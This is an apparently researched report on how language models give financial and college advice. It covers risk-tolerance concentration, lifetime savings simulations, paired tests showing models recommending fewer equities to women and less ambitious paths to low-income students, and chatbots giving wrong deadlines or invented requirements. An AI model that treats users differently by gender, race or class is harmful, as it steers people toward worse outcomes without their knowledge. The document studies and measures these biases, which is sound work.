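The index is the sum of the squared shares of importance, so shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Six equal shares give 6 × (1/6)², or about 0.17, and the index is 1 if a single fact has all the importance. GPT-4o's index for equities was 0.78. Almost all of that came from risk tolerance, which had a share of 0.882 and so contributed 0.882², or about 0.778.

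Ross and Lo report that self-reported risk tolerance carried 57 to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, and that GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Their detailed results for the two largest conventional types of investment show how much the models differ:

| Weight of risk tolerance | Equities | Equities, with web search | Fixed income | Fixed income, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
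| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

GPT-4o and Nano fall within the range of 57 to 88%. Mini and the full GPT-5.4 fall below it without web search, though risk tolerance is still the most important fact for both.

A high concentration is sometimes appropriate. In all four models, the most important fact for tax-advantaged accounts was whether the client had an education goal, with a share of 84% in GPT-4o. These accounts include college savings plans, which few people without an education goal need. The evidence for heuristic collapse therefore comes mainly from equities and bonds.

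Researchers disagree about whether risk tolerance should dominate there. Ross and Lo cite a study of 32 LLMs by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, who found the same pattern. They considered it broadly appropriate because standard portfolio theory also matches investments to a client's attitude to risk. Ross and Lo respond that suitability standards cover a client's capacity for risk as well as willingness. A 70-year-old with large debts may call himself aggressive, but he has little time to recover from a crash. Stated tolerance is also unreliable, since people overestimate it when markets are rising. This response is convincing for GPT-4o, which gave all other factors combined only about 12% of the weight in its equity recommendations. It is less convincing for GPT-5.4, because nobody has established how much weight those factors should get.

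Web search had mixed effects. The models almost never searched when Ross and Lo only offered or encouraged it, so one version of the test required it. With search required, concentration in GPT-4o fell by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, and barely changed for bonds. The paper's text reports a 16% rise for equities, but risk tolerance's share fell from 88.2% to 80.8%, which implies a drop of about 16%, so the sign is probably a mistake.

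Searching also spread each client's money across more kinds of investment, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. Ross and Lo measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two clients get identical portfolios. The average for the full GPT-5.4 rose from 0.36 to 0.43, roughly the same as two clients having 60% of their money in the same places instead of 53%. Ross and Lo suggest that the searches led the models to a common set of current products. The two LLMs used as judges usually rated GPT-5.4's explanations higher after a search, as more specific and thorough, but a client could not tell from those explanations that the portfolio had become less personal.

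The similarity scores also complicate the main result, because GPT-4o relied most on a single fact yet gave the most varied portfolios, with an average similarity of 0.26. The index measures how evenly a model uses the client's details, but not how much the portfolio changes in response. A model that uses ten facts can vary its portfolios less than one that responds strongly to risk tolerance alone. Good advice needs to draw on several details and adjust the portfolio enough to reflect them, so neither number is sufficient to measure its quality.

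### Compared with a human adviser, or with nobody

Human advisers also make mistakes, so none of these results shows that people would do better elsewhere. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a direct comparison in which Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy had 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs assess the same ten fictional wealthy clients and choose one of seven portfolios for each.

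The human advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, particularly when they recommended riskier portfolios. This also makes the advice fit the client less well, because it depends partly on who gives it. Most of the LLM set-ups were instead too cautious and responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients. But one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations, and some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did.

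The researchers also estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and about £189,100 under the most cautious LLM set-up. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year reduces the human figure to £190,300, and with a fee above 1.03% the LLM comes out ahead. But these estimates are for hypothetical investors and only compare choices between seven portfolios. An adviser may also justify the fee in other ways, such as by stopping a client from selling in a panic or spotting a tax problem.

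There is no comparable evidence on false facts and wrong sums. A human adviser answering Saturn's 121 questions from memory would surely miss some of the required points too. Advisers can look up the rules before they reply, but a fair test would then let the chatbots search as well. Human and AI advice are also becoming harder to separate, because Saturn's customers are advisers who use AI in their work.

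About 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. For adults who don't, a lifetime simulation by Taha Choukhmane of MIT and colleagues is more relevant. Michigan Public reports that people in the simulation who followed AI advice generally ended up with more savings than if they had not. This is plausible even if chatbots often make errors, because much of the benefit comes from simple advice, such as saving more, on which they are fairly reliable.

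Errors matter more when a decision is hard to reverse. A user can spot and correct a household budgeting mistake within a month, but may not discover a mistake about pension tax until the bill arrives. According to MIT CSAIL, Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the study on heuristic collapse, recommends using current models to frame questions, map out options and prepare for a conversation with a human adviser, rather than acting directly on their output. People who can't afford an adviser can at least check any rule, rate or deadline on an official website before they move money.

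## Who gets worse financial advice?

In the lifetime simulation in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), people who followed AI advice generally ended up with more savings, but how much more depended on who had written the questions. When the questions came from women, from people who know less about finance or from people who had not used AI for financial advice before, the advice led to about 4 to 6% less wealth at age 60.

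### A simulated lifetime of advice

Most tests of AI financial advice use questions that researchers made up. Choukhmane and colleagues instead asked 1,000 US adults to write their own, and kept the 952 who passed their quality checks. Each person described their finances and wrote two requests for advice, one on how much to spend over the coming year and one on how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. The sample broadly matched US adults on age, gender and income, but 15% were unemployed, compared with 3% of the adult population.

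The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most. For each year of each life, a program randomly picked the prompts of a real respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. For example, a 25-year-old respondent who earned about $75,000 and had $80,000 saved wanted to go out more without sacrificing those savings, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. The program gave these prompts to a simulated 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 and savings of $24,380.

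GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time of the analysis, answered in 200 words or fewer. It suggested keeping three to six months' expenses in an emergency fund and automatically investing 15 to 25% of gross pay. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, used fixed rules to convert this answer into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for diversified equity funds, which hold shares in many companies. The program then randomly drew that year's investment returns and any job loss or change in pay, and updated the 26-year-old's income and savings for age 27.

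Choukhmane and colleagues compared these lives with what the respondents said they did with their money. They also compared them with a life-cycle model, which economists use to calculate how much a person should spend, save and invest at each age, given the risks of unemployment, falling markets and early death. The figures here come from the July 2026 version of their paper unless the text mentions the March draft. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model that they added in July, produced similar results.

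### Better than what most people do

Following the advice would move most people closer to what economic theory recommends. About a third of the respondents owned no equities, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. In their March draft, Choukhmane and colleagues put the share who would own equities at over 99%. In the July version, they call ownership near-universal, and their detailed results show 87% among workers in their twenties and 100% among older workers. The rate is lower for the younger group because GPT-5.2 usually recommended building an emergency fund first.

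On average, the simulated people held about 65% of their wealth in equities and reduced this share after about age 45. Nearly all of it was in diversified funds, with only small amounts in individual companies, gold or cryptocurrency.

Part of the improvement comes from assuming that people follow the advice every year for decades. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, ownership of equities rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulated people also never borrow or buy a house. The results show the effect of following the advice, but not how many people would follow it.

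The faults are clearer when the advice is compared with the life-cycle model. GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb, and 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. For retirees, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, which matches a rule many financial advisers use. Withdrawals in the life-cycle model were almost always larger. A retiree who never withdraws more than 4% is unlikely to run out of money but may die with a large sum unspent, and few respondents had said they wanted to leave an inheritance.

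The advice was also too strict after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage even for people with plenty of savings. Simulated people in their fifties who were out of work had an average of $1.2 million, but under the advice they spent only about $25,000 a year. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss because people draw on their savings.

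Some of these faults shrank when the researchers replaced the respondents' prompts with a structured "academic" prompt, which listed the person's age, income and savings, stated the expected returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a financial adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. In the March draft, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped from 98% to 9%. But the academic prompt also stated that the person did not care about wealth after death, which is a direct reason to withdraw more. Missing figures explain little of the change, since 92% of withdrawals were still at or below 4% when the researchers added the figures to the respondents' own prompts and asked directly for dollar amounts.

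Neither kind of prompt led to much rebalancing, which means selling some equities after they rise or buying more after they fall to keep the planned mix of investments. GPT-5.2 tended to advise people on where to put new savings without suggesting changes to their existing investments.

### Whose questions lead to less wealth

Choukhmane and colleagues compared groups by rerunning the simulation with only men's prompts, then only women's. They also split the prompts by financial literacy and by experience with AI. The simulated people had the same pay, job losses and investment returns each time, so any gap between groups had to come from the prompts and the answers to them.

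| Prompts from | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Gap in average percentage held in equities | Main reason for lower wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.94 points | Fewer equities |
| People with lower financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.64 points | Fewer equities |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 0.43 points | Less saving |

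These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors in the March draft imply that the gender gap in wealth could be between about 1% and 7%. That draft also reports larger gaps in equities than the July version, at 3.48 points for gender and 2.35 for financial literacy. The wealth gaps are almost identical in the two versions, so the simulated lives probably did not change. More likely, the March figures cover all risky assets and the July figures only equities.

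"Lower financial literacy" here means getting at least one of five quiz questions wrong, which 63% of respondents did. One of these respondents said they knew very little about stocks and asked which to buy. Knowing financial terms doesn't make someone prudent, though, as one respondent with a perfect score described trading futures several times a day with a $10,000 account. The lower-scoring group received advice to save slightly more, but that did not make up for having less in equities.

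For people new to AI, the gap comes from advice about saving. One newcomer asked how much of a $20-an-hour wage they could spend freely while still putting away $200 a month. An experienced user told the model to act as a chartered financial analyst with over 20 years' experience and asked how much more they could keep adding to their portfolio. Someone who asks how much they can spend will probably get an answer about spending, even if they could afford to save more.

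Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that women's prompts were more likely to include words such as "family", "grocery" and "pay", while men's more often included "strategy", "crypto" and "growth". Women also wrote more about debt and safe savings products, according to Choukhmane and colleagues. A good adviser would respond to a client's debts, so some of the difference in advice may be appropriate. But the program had replaced the incomes and savings in these prompts, so the rest of the wording led to different portfolios for people with the same finances.

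Less wealth at 60 doesn't always mean worse advice, because equities are risky. The simulation assumes that they return 6.4 points a year more than safe savings, based on US data from 1925 to 2006, so a group that holds fewer equities will end up poorer on average but lose less in a crash. Compared with the life-cycle model, the lower equity percentages appear to have put younger people at a disadvantage. The model puts 97% of the wealth of workers in their thirties into equities, whereas the advice for the whole sample led to 69%, so advising women of that age to hold even less moves them further from the benchmark. For people in their fifties, the model and the advice almost match, at 67% and 66%.

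### How much comes from the question, and how much from the model

Women's lower percentages could come from what women ask or from how the model responds to women. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of respondents whose prompts did not reveal their gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some women's prompts therefore carried the label "man", and some men's prompts the label "woman". They then estimated this equation for the working years:

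Y = β_D × (woman wrote the prompt) + β_S × (prompt has the label "woman") + group effect + error

Y is the change in the percentage held in diversified equity funds that results from one year's advice. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The group effect ensures that the comparison is between people of similar age, income and employment status. β_D measures the effect of what women write (demand), and β_S measures the effect of the label on otherwise identical prompts (supply). The estimates were −0.96 points for β_D and −0.54 for β_S. Compared with a man's prompt labelled "man", the differences are:

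| | Label "man" | Label "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Man's prompt | 0 | −0.54 points |
| Woman's prompt | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap (0.96 points) comes from what people ask, and about one-third from how the model answers. The March draft's combined gap was 1.46 points, with almost the same split. Given the standard errors, the model's share could plausibly be between a fifth and a half. Gender labels had no effect on recommendations for individual stocks, gold or cryptocurrency, where the whole gap came from the prompts.

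The split applies to a single year's investment advice. The March draft and Vereckey's article apply it to the gap in wealth, but the July version explains that the experiment does not split the lifetime gap. The experiment also tests only an explicit statement of gender, while a chatbot may infer gender from subtler hints in a user's wording or have it stored from an earlier conversation.

The same test with "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White" showed no clear effect from the labels. Black respondents' prompts led to 0.66 points more in diversified equity funds than White respondents' prompts, and Asian respondents' prompts led to 0.65 points less. Only about 6% of the sample, or fewer than 60 people, were Asian, so a few unusual prompts could influence the Asian result. Choukhmane and colleagues warn that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements of race, and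 that such models could still respond to names or dialect.

### Other tests of gender and race

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, ran a paired test on 33 LLMs from five companies, changing only the word "man" to "woman". The models recommended 1.8 points less in equity funds for women. The gap appeared across companies, in older and newer models, and in simpler and more complex ones, so it is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.2.

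This gap is more than three times the 0.54 points in the label experiment, although both measure how models respond to a stated gender. The prompts may explain the difference, because ordinary people's descriptions of their debts, plans and worries give a model more information to respond to. Foltyn and Olsson found that supplying more information about the investor reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Ross and Lo found that stated risk tolerance dominates many portfolio recommendations, so one reason may be that a model infers risk tolerance from gender when the client doesn't state it.

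Leaving gender out of the prompt doesn't necessarily prevent gender bias in the advice. For *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4, each giving a stereotypically male or female profession but no gender. A summary of the research by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, reports that the advice for "feminine" professions was less risky, simpler and more patronising. Professions also differ in pay and job security, which could justify some difference in risk but not the patronising tone.

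By contrast, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from Bond University in Australia, found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. Three newer models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 fictional investors. But the profiles included risk tolerance and time horizon, so the models had less to infer, and a choice between three portfolios is too coarse to detect most gaps of one or two points. The result is good evidence against large differences in treatment but weak evidence against small ones.

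The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which researchers changed only the client's race and gender. When they asked how much a 30-year-old with a family and a $100,000 income should keep for emergencies, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 every time. In a scenario about investing $300,000, Meta AI recommended safer portfolios with fewer stocks for women, and DeepSeek recommended that African Americans hold no cash. All seven chatbots recommended that every retiree withdraw 4% a year.

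Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that a chatbot's advice may reflect an assumption that a minority man would need longer to find a new job, and therefore a larger emergency fund. That could explain the emergency funds but not DeepSeek's advice to hold no cash. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since there were only three scenarios. Choukhmane and colleagues ran each respondent's prompt through the whole process five times, and the median standard deviation of the recommended share in equities was 6.5 percentage points. A user who changes "man" to "woman" and asks again may therefore see a large change that has nothing to do with gender.

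### What a gap of 1.8 points costs

If equities return 5 points a year more than the safer investments that replace them, holding 1.8 points less in equities lowers the annual return by 0.018 × 5, or 0.09 points. Over 40 years, a lump sum grows to about (1 − 0.0009)⁴⁰, or 0.965, of what it would otherwise have been, a loss of roughly 3.5%. If it would have grown to $350,000, the loss is about $12,000. Someone who invests the same sum every year loses closer to 2%, because much of the money has less time to grow.

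The result depends on the assumed return. If equities return only 3 points more than safer investments, the lump sum shrinks by about 2%. For comparison, an adviser's fee of 1% a year would shrink it by about 33% over the same 40 years.

Human advisers also treat women differently. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the minutes of about 27,000 advisory meetings. Advisers recommended funds with higher annual costs to women, even after accounting for risk, and gave them rebates on upfront fees less often. Women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, but men with more aptitude did not. The evidence of stereotyping was stronger for male advisers. Higher fees reduce returns without reducing risk, so they are harder to defend than a slightly more cautious portfolio.

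### Can different advice for women and men be justified?

Choukhmane told Vereckey that some difference in advice to men and women is desirable, because they differ in life expectancy and income risk. Women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer. That is a good reason to save more or withdraw less each year in retirement, but not to hold fewer equities, because the savings also have more time to recover from a crash.

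The models' advice doesn't follow this reasoning. In the label experiment, the estimated effect of the label "woman" was a fall of 1.76 points in the recommended saving rate, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The University of Georgia's chatbots recommended the same withdrawal rate for men and women, but equal treatment makes sense there because the retiree was married, and a couple's savings must last until both have died, whichever spouse asks.

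Income risk is a better argument for caution, since someone who might lose their job should keep more in cash. Women may also prefer less risk on average. Choukhmane and colleagues accept that a model may use gender as a signal for such traits, but they call it a coarse signal and would prefer users to see the model's assumptions. A woman with a secure teaching job may be able to take more risk than a man who lives on commission. If a chatbot gives her the average woman's portfolio, the advice is wrong for her even if the average is accurate.

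One way to tell inference from stereotype is to give the model the information that gender supposedly stands for. If a model treats women as more cautious only because the prompt omits their risk tolerance or job security, adding those details should close the gap. The gap shrank when Foltyn and Olsson added information, which suggests that inference explains part of it. The rest looks more like stereotype, though a model could still be using gender to infer something the prompt left out.

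A model that adjusts its advice for women's longer lives should also adjust for other facts that affect life expectancy, such as smoking. If it responds only to gender, life expectancy is probably not the reason. Its advice to women should also differ from its advice to men in a consistent direction. Three of the University of Georgia's chatbots recommended larger emergency funds for women, but *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) gives an example from India in which a man is advised to build a fund worth six months of essential expenses and a woman only three. In another example, the man is advised to save at least 10% of his monthly income, and the woman to save regularly even if she can manage only 100 rupees a month. If women's incomes are less secure, a smaller emergency fund is the wrong response, though these two examples don't show how often such differences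 occur.

A chatbot could avoid much of this guesswork by asking about job security, dependants and attitude to losses before recommending a portfolio. These questions would also help with the gaps by financial literacy and AI experience, and with the larger part of the gender gap, which comes from what people write. New investors often don't know which details matter, and they would no longer have to work that out before asking for help.

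## Is AI advice on courses and colleges fair to every student?

Educational planning covers the courses a student takes at school, the college and subject they apply for, and what they do after graduating. Early choices limit later ones. A 14-year-old who skips advanced mathematics may not qualify for an engineering degree at 17.

US school counsellors give this advice alongside their work on attendance, behaviour and family problems. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA) recommends 250 students per counsellor. The national figure was 371 in 2024–25 (ASCA, 2026), and ASCA's *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025* lists state figures from 172 in Vermont to 570 in Arizona. High schools are better staffed, with an estimated 195 to 224 students per counsellor, compared with 571 to 694 in the lower grades. The shortage is therefore worst in the years when many schools first sort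 pupils into faster and slower mathematics classes.

Prothero (2026), in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, reports a survey of more than 5,000 high school students by EAB, an education consulting company. The share using AI to research colleges rose from 26% in spring 2025 to 46% by the end of that year. About one in five had dropped a college from their list because of a chatbot's answer, and a quarter had ruled out a subject after using AI for research. In October 2026, OpenAI added a college planner to ChatGPT for Teens to help students track application deadlines, financial aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications*).

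### A paired test with 243,000 answers

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of school students and changed only each student's label. The control label was "a student". Of the other 14 labels, eight combined a race (African American, Hispanic, Asian or White) with male or female, four gave a social class (low-income, working-class, middle-class or affluent), and two described first-generation students and students from immigrant families.

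The descriptions had nine levels of detail. The shortest gave only the label and the decision to make. Others added some background, vague praise or vague criticism. The most concrete gave strong, average or weak figures, such as a grade point average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance. In the last two levels, the figures conflicted with the teachers' comments.

Adamczyk and colleagues placed these students in ten counselling situations, including course placement, selection for gifted programmes, college counselling, graduation planning and a disciplinary incident. Each situation had three multiple-choice questions. One question on graduation planning had options ranging from a service job to a professional career. The researchers told six models to answer as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience and to give only a letter from A to D, which they converted into a score from 1 to 4.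 With ten versions of each description, there were 15 × 9 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 40,500 answers per model, or 243,000 in total.

Bias is the difference between the mean score with a label and the mean score for the control:

Δ = mean(label) − mean("a student")

If "a student" averaged 2.8 and "a low-income student" averaged 2.3, Δ would be −0.5, the same change as if half the answers had moved down by one option. Subtracting one group's Δ from another's gives the gap between them, because the control score cancels out.

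### Which students the models rated lower

In six of the ten situations, the answers to the three questions were consistent enough to combine. That gave 6 × 9 × 14 = 756 comparisons with the control, of which 111 (14.7%) were statistically significant. Adamczyk and colleagues used a correction that keeps the expected share of chance findings among the significant results below 5%, so only about five or six of the 111 are likely to be due to chance.

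The 14.7% is an average over all levels of detail. When the models had only the label to go on, the gaps between social classes were large:

| Label, with no other details | Graduation planning | College counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Affluent | +0.39 | +0.47 |
| Gap between the two | 0.98 | 0.89 |

A gap of 0.98 is almost a full option on a four-option scale. Working-class students received scores similar to low-income students' scores. The models also steered affluent students towards advanced courses and gifted programmes more often.

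The results for race were mixed. In college counselling, the models rated African American girls 0.37 above the control and Asian girls 0.36 above it. Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below the control for extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it for gifted programmes. Research on teachers has also found high expectations of Asian students, but has usually found that teachers underestimate Black students. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training overcorrected the models.

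A model can rate a group above the control without favouring it over the others. When the description contained vague criticism, such as a remark that the student was sometimes disengaged, every racial label, including White, raised the rating. The models may judge students less harshly whenever the prompt mentions race. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, and the clearest result in the study on that comparison is the gap between affluent and low-income students.

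Part of the class gap may reflect accurate forecasting. Two of the three questions on graduation planning are about what will probably happen to the student, and poorer students in the US are less likely to finish a degree. But college counselling includes a direct question about what to recommend, and the gap there is nearly as wide. A counsellor who recommends less ambitious options to every poor student makes the forecast more likely to come true.

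### Concrete information reduces the bias

The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. For the class labels, it fell from 0.31 with no details to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. For the racial labels, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. A bias of 0.07 is equivalent to one answer in 14 moving by one option.

The models probably use the label to guess what the description leaves out. Foltyn and Olsson's test of investment advice is consistent with this, because the gender gap there narrowed when the prompt contained more about the investor. An effect of the scale is less likely. A student with excellent grades would get the top score whatever the label, but the bias also shrank for students with average grades, whose scores could move both ways.

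Adding details about a student did not always reduce bias. DeepSeek Reasoner rated labelled students 0.29 above the control on average even when it had their grades and attendance. When models judged whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances, concrete figures reversed the bias without making it smaller. Students from immigrant families scored 0.25 below the control when the model was given vague praise, meaning the models blamed them more, and 0.30 above it when given average grades.

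The results also varied by model. GPT-5.2 showed a significant bias for only one of the 14 labels, working-class, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor. A school could run the same test on a counselling tool before using it.

Because the models answered only with single letters, these results are limited evidence about real conversations. A chatbot that can write freely might ask for the student's grades before recommending anything, soften a low rating with caveats, or make condescending remarks. Students seldom say they are working-class, though they may mention a part-time job or a parent's occupation, and the study doesn't show how models respond to such hints. The prompts also resemble a counsellor asking about a pupil more than a pupil asking for herself. No real students took part, so nobody knows how many would have aimed lower after reading the advice.

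Low expectations can affect teaching too. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), Weissburg, Anand and colleagues had nine LLMs choose explanations for students with different labels, such as low-income or high-income, and also had some of them write their own. The bias was largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates, it used apples and oranges for a low-income student and mentioned international business to a high-income one. The three main models all wrote in simpler language for poorer students, but two of them tended to go against the stereotypes when choosing between existing texts. A pupil who keeps getting the easier explanation will be less prepared for the advanced course, although the study didn't test college advice.

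Whether models disadvantage poorer students depends on the task. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) had LLMs admit or reject college applicants and found that they favoured those from poorer backgrounds over others with the same academic record. A model may treat poverty as an obstacle the applicant has overcome when prompted to make admissions decisions, but as a reason for modest plans when prompted to counsel students. It could therefore advise a student not to apply to a college whose own screening tool would have favoured them.

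### Which universities do the models recommend?

To see which colleges models would name without four options to choose from, *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) to recommend three universities where an applicant had a good chance of being accepted for a master's degree. The 360 fictional applicants combined 40 nationalities, three gender labels (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes.

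Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the US and the UK, which have about 19% of the universities in the QS world ranking that the researchers used. Students who go abroad often choose those two countries, so 19% isn't the right target, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the applicant wanted to study abroad. India has 46 universities in the ranking, and in the results by country, Llama recommended one of them and the other two models recommended none. Asking for universities within reach of the applicant's home added some in Nigeria and Ghana but did not improve the score for India or Brazil. It also lowered the average standing of the recommended universities.

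Economic class changed the recommendations as well. Shailya and colleagues scored each university from 1, for the top of the ranking, to 0, for those at or below 1,200th place or not ranked at all:

| Model | High-class applicants | Low-class applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The basic prompt contained no grades, so academic performance can't explain why the models recommended lower-ranked universities to poorer applicants. Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping", because many leading universities offer scholarships. Recommending a cheaper university can still be good advice for someone with little money. But the study measured accessibility by the distance between capital cities, not by fees or living costs, so it can't show whether the models were recommending affordable universities or just less prestigious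 ones.

The gender results are harder to defend. The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences, and transgender applicants towards gender studies and social work. In one version of the prompt, the applicants had an engineering background, distinctions and excellent internships, but the models still made many suggestions in social policy to women and transgender applicants. Concrete details of this kind reduced bias for Adamczyk and colleagues. The results may differ because the models in the university test are much smaller and older. Models of that size are cheap to run, which makes them attractive to companies that build advising chatbots.

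Early versions of ChatGPT also showed significant differences in the majors they suggested to high school students whose profiles differed by race, gender, income and test scores, according to *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023).

LLMs may also recommend famous universities too often to all students. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gupta and Ranjan in which top-ranked institutions made up 72% of the suggestions but less than 9% of actual enrolment. A student who applies only to these universities may receive no offers.

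Even correct information can mislead students into not applying to colleges that might admit them. Naviance, a college-planning program used in many US high schools, shows students the grades and test scores of earlier applicants from their school. Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues found that students were less likely to apply to a college when their own results were below the average for those it had admitted. But about half of successful applicants are below that average, according to Times Higher Education's *Sharing historic admissions grades 'has unintended consequences'*. A chatbot that compares a student's grades with a college's average could discourage applications in the same way, so it should also give the range of grades that the college accepts.

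### Wrong hours, deadlines and entry requirements

A recommendation is of little use if the student misses the deadline. Requirements differ between colleges and change without a central announcement, according to *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026), and an error can lead to a rejected application. The College Investor, a personal finance site, tested Google's AI Overviews in 2025 and found that many of the wrong answers concerned changes to student loans and financial aid.

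The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes journalists' tests of the chatbots that community colleges provide. The chatbots usually answered general questions well and specific ones badly. The one at East Los Angeles College gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office and named a president who had left the post. When the journalists asked it in Spanish whether they needed a Social Security number to enrol, it sent them to the registrar's office to update their number. When they asked in English, it changed the subject to financial aid. Immigrant students are the most likely to need that answer, since some have no Social Security number.

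That chatbot takes its answers from a list of common questions, which staff review once or twice a year. Since 2021, its district has approved about $3.8 million in contracts that run until 2029. Santa Monica College pays $57,000 a year for a chatbot that uses ChatGPT to draw answers from the college's website. It answered most questions correctly, but at first it did not mention the campus wellbeing centre when the journalists asked about counselling. An engineering student from Indonesia told The Markup that he would still ask a person about anything that could affect his visa.

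Models can also add requirements when they advise students applying abroad. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (Daitx and Amar, 2025) tested 14 models on questions about admissions, visas and scholarships, and measured how well the reference material given to the models supported the statements in each answer. Scores ranged from 0.51 for a small open OpenAI model to 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 scored 0.67, so roughly a third of its statements had no support in the references, and switching on its step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 0.60. Unsupported statements aren't necessarily false, but if a model invents a required document, the applicant may pay for it needlessly or give up.

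Daitx and Amar work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to universities abroad. The questions came from its advising work, and AI models graded the answers. The scores measure how well the references support the answers, so they aren't comparable with the error rates that Which? and Saturn reported for money questions. A wrongly stated requirement also does more harm to students who use a chatbot because they have no counsellor. They may never discover the error, whereas a student with a good counsellor can check the requirement with one email.

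### What advising chatbots have changed in field trials

The best evidence on real students comes from text-message chatbots, which are much simpler than ChatGPT. Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed 8,708 students at California State University, Northridge, for four years. The university randomly assigned half of the study's 2018 and 2019 entrants to receive chatbot messages as well as the usual emails. The chatbot sent reminders and encouragement, and matched students' questions to staff-approved answers. If it found no good match, a staff member replied.

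Among students who had not yet registered for classes, those who got a text reminder from the chatbot were 34 percentage points more likely than the control group to register by mid-August. By mid-September the gap had shrunk to 2 points, because most of the control group had registered too. Reminders about a summer preparation course raised registration by 11 points after the first message and 20 points after the second.

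Over the four years, however, the chatbot had no detectable effect on grades, credits earned, continued enrolment or graduation. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is small for education research. Students in the chatbot group may have passed messages on to friends in the control group, which would hide part of any benefit. Mata and colleagues also found no significant differences in enrolment or grades when they looked separately at women, Hispanic students, students eligible for grants for low-income families and those first in their family to go to college. The chatbot doesn't seem to have widened or narrowed the gaps between these groups.

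Chatbots have done more when the task was narrower. At Georgia State University, a chatbot raised on-time enrolment by 3.3 percentage points among admitted students who had committed to attend. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) later tested a chatbot in two large online courses there. It sent two or three messages a week about due dates and missing work. Students who received these messages were 4 percentage points more likely to earn an A or B, and were also more likely to go to tutoring. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by 7 points on average, while men's did not change. The benefit didn't carry over to other courses or to the following semester.

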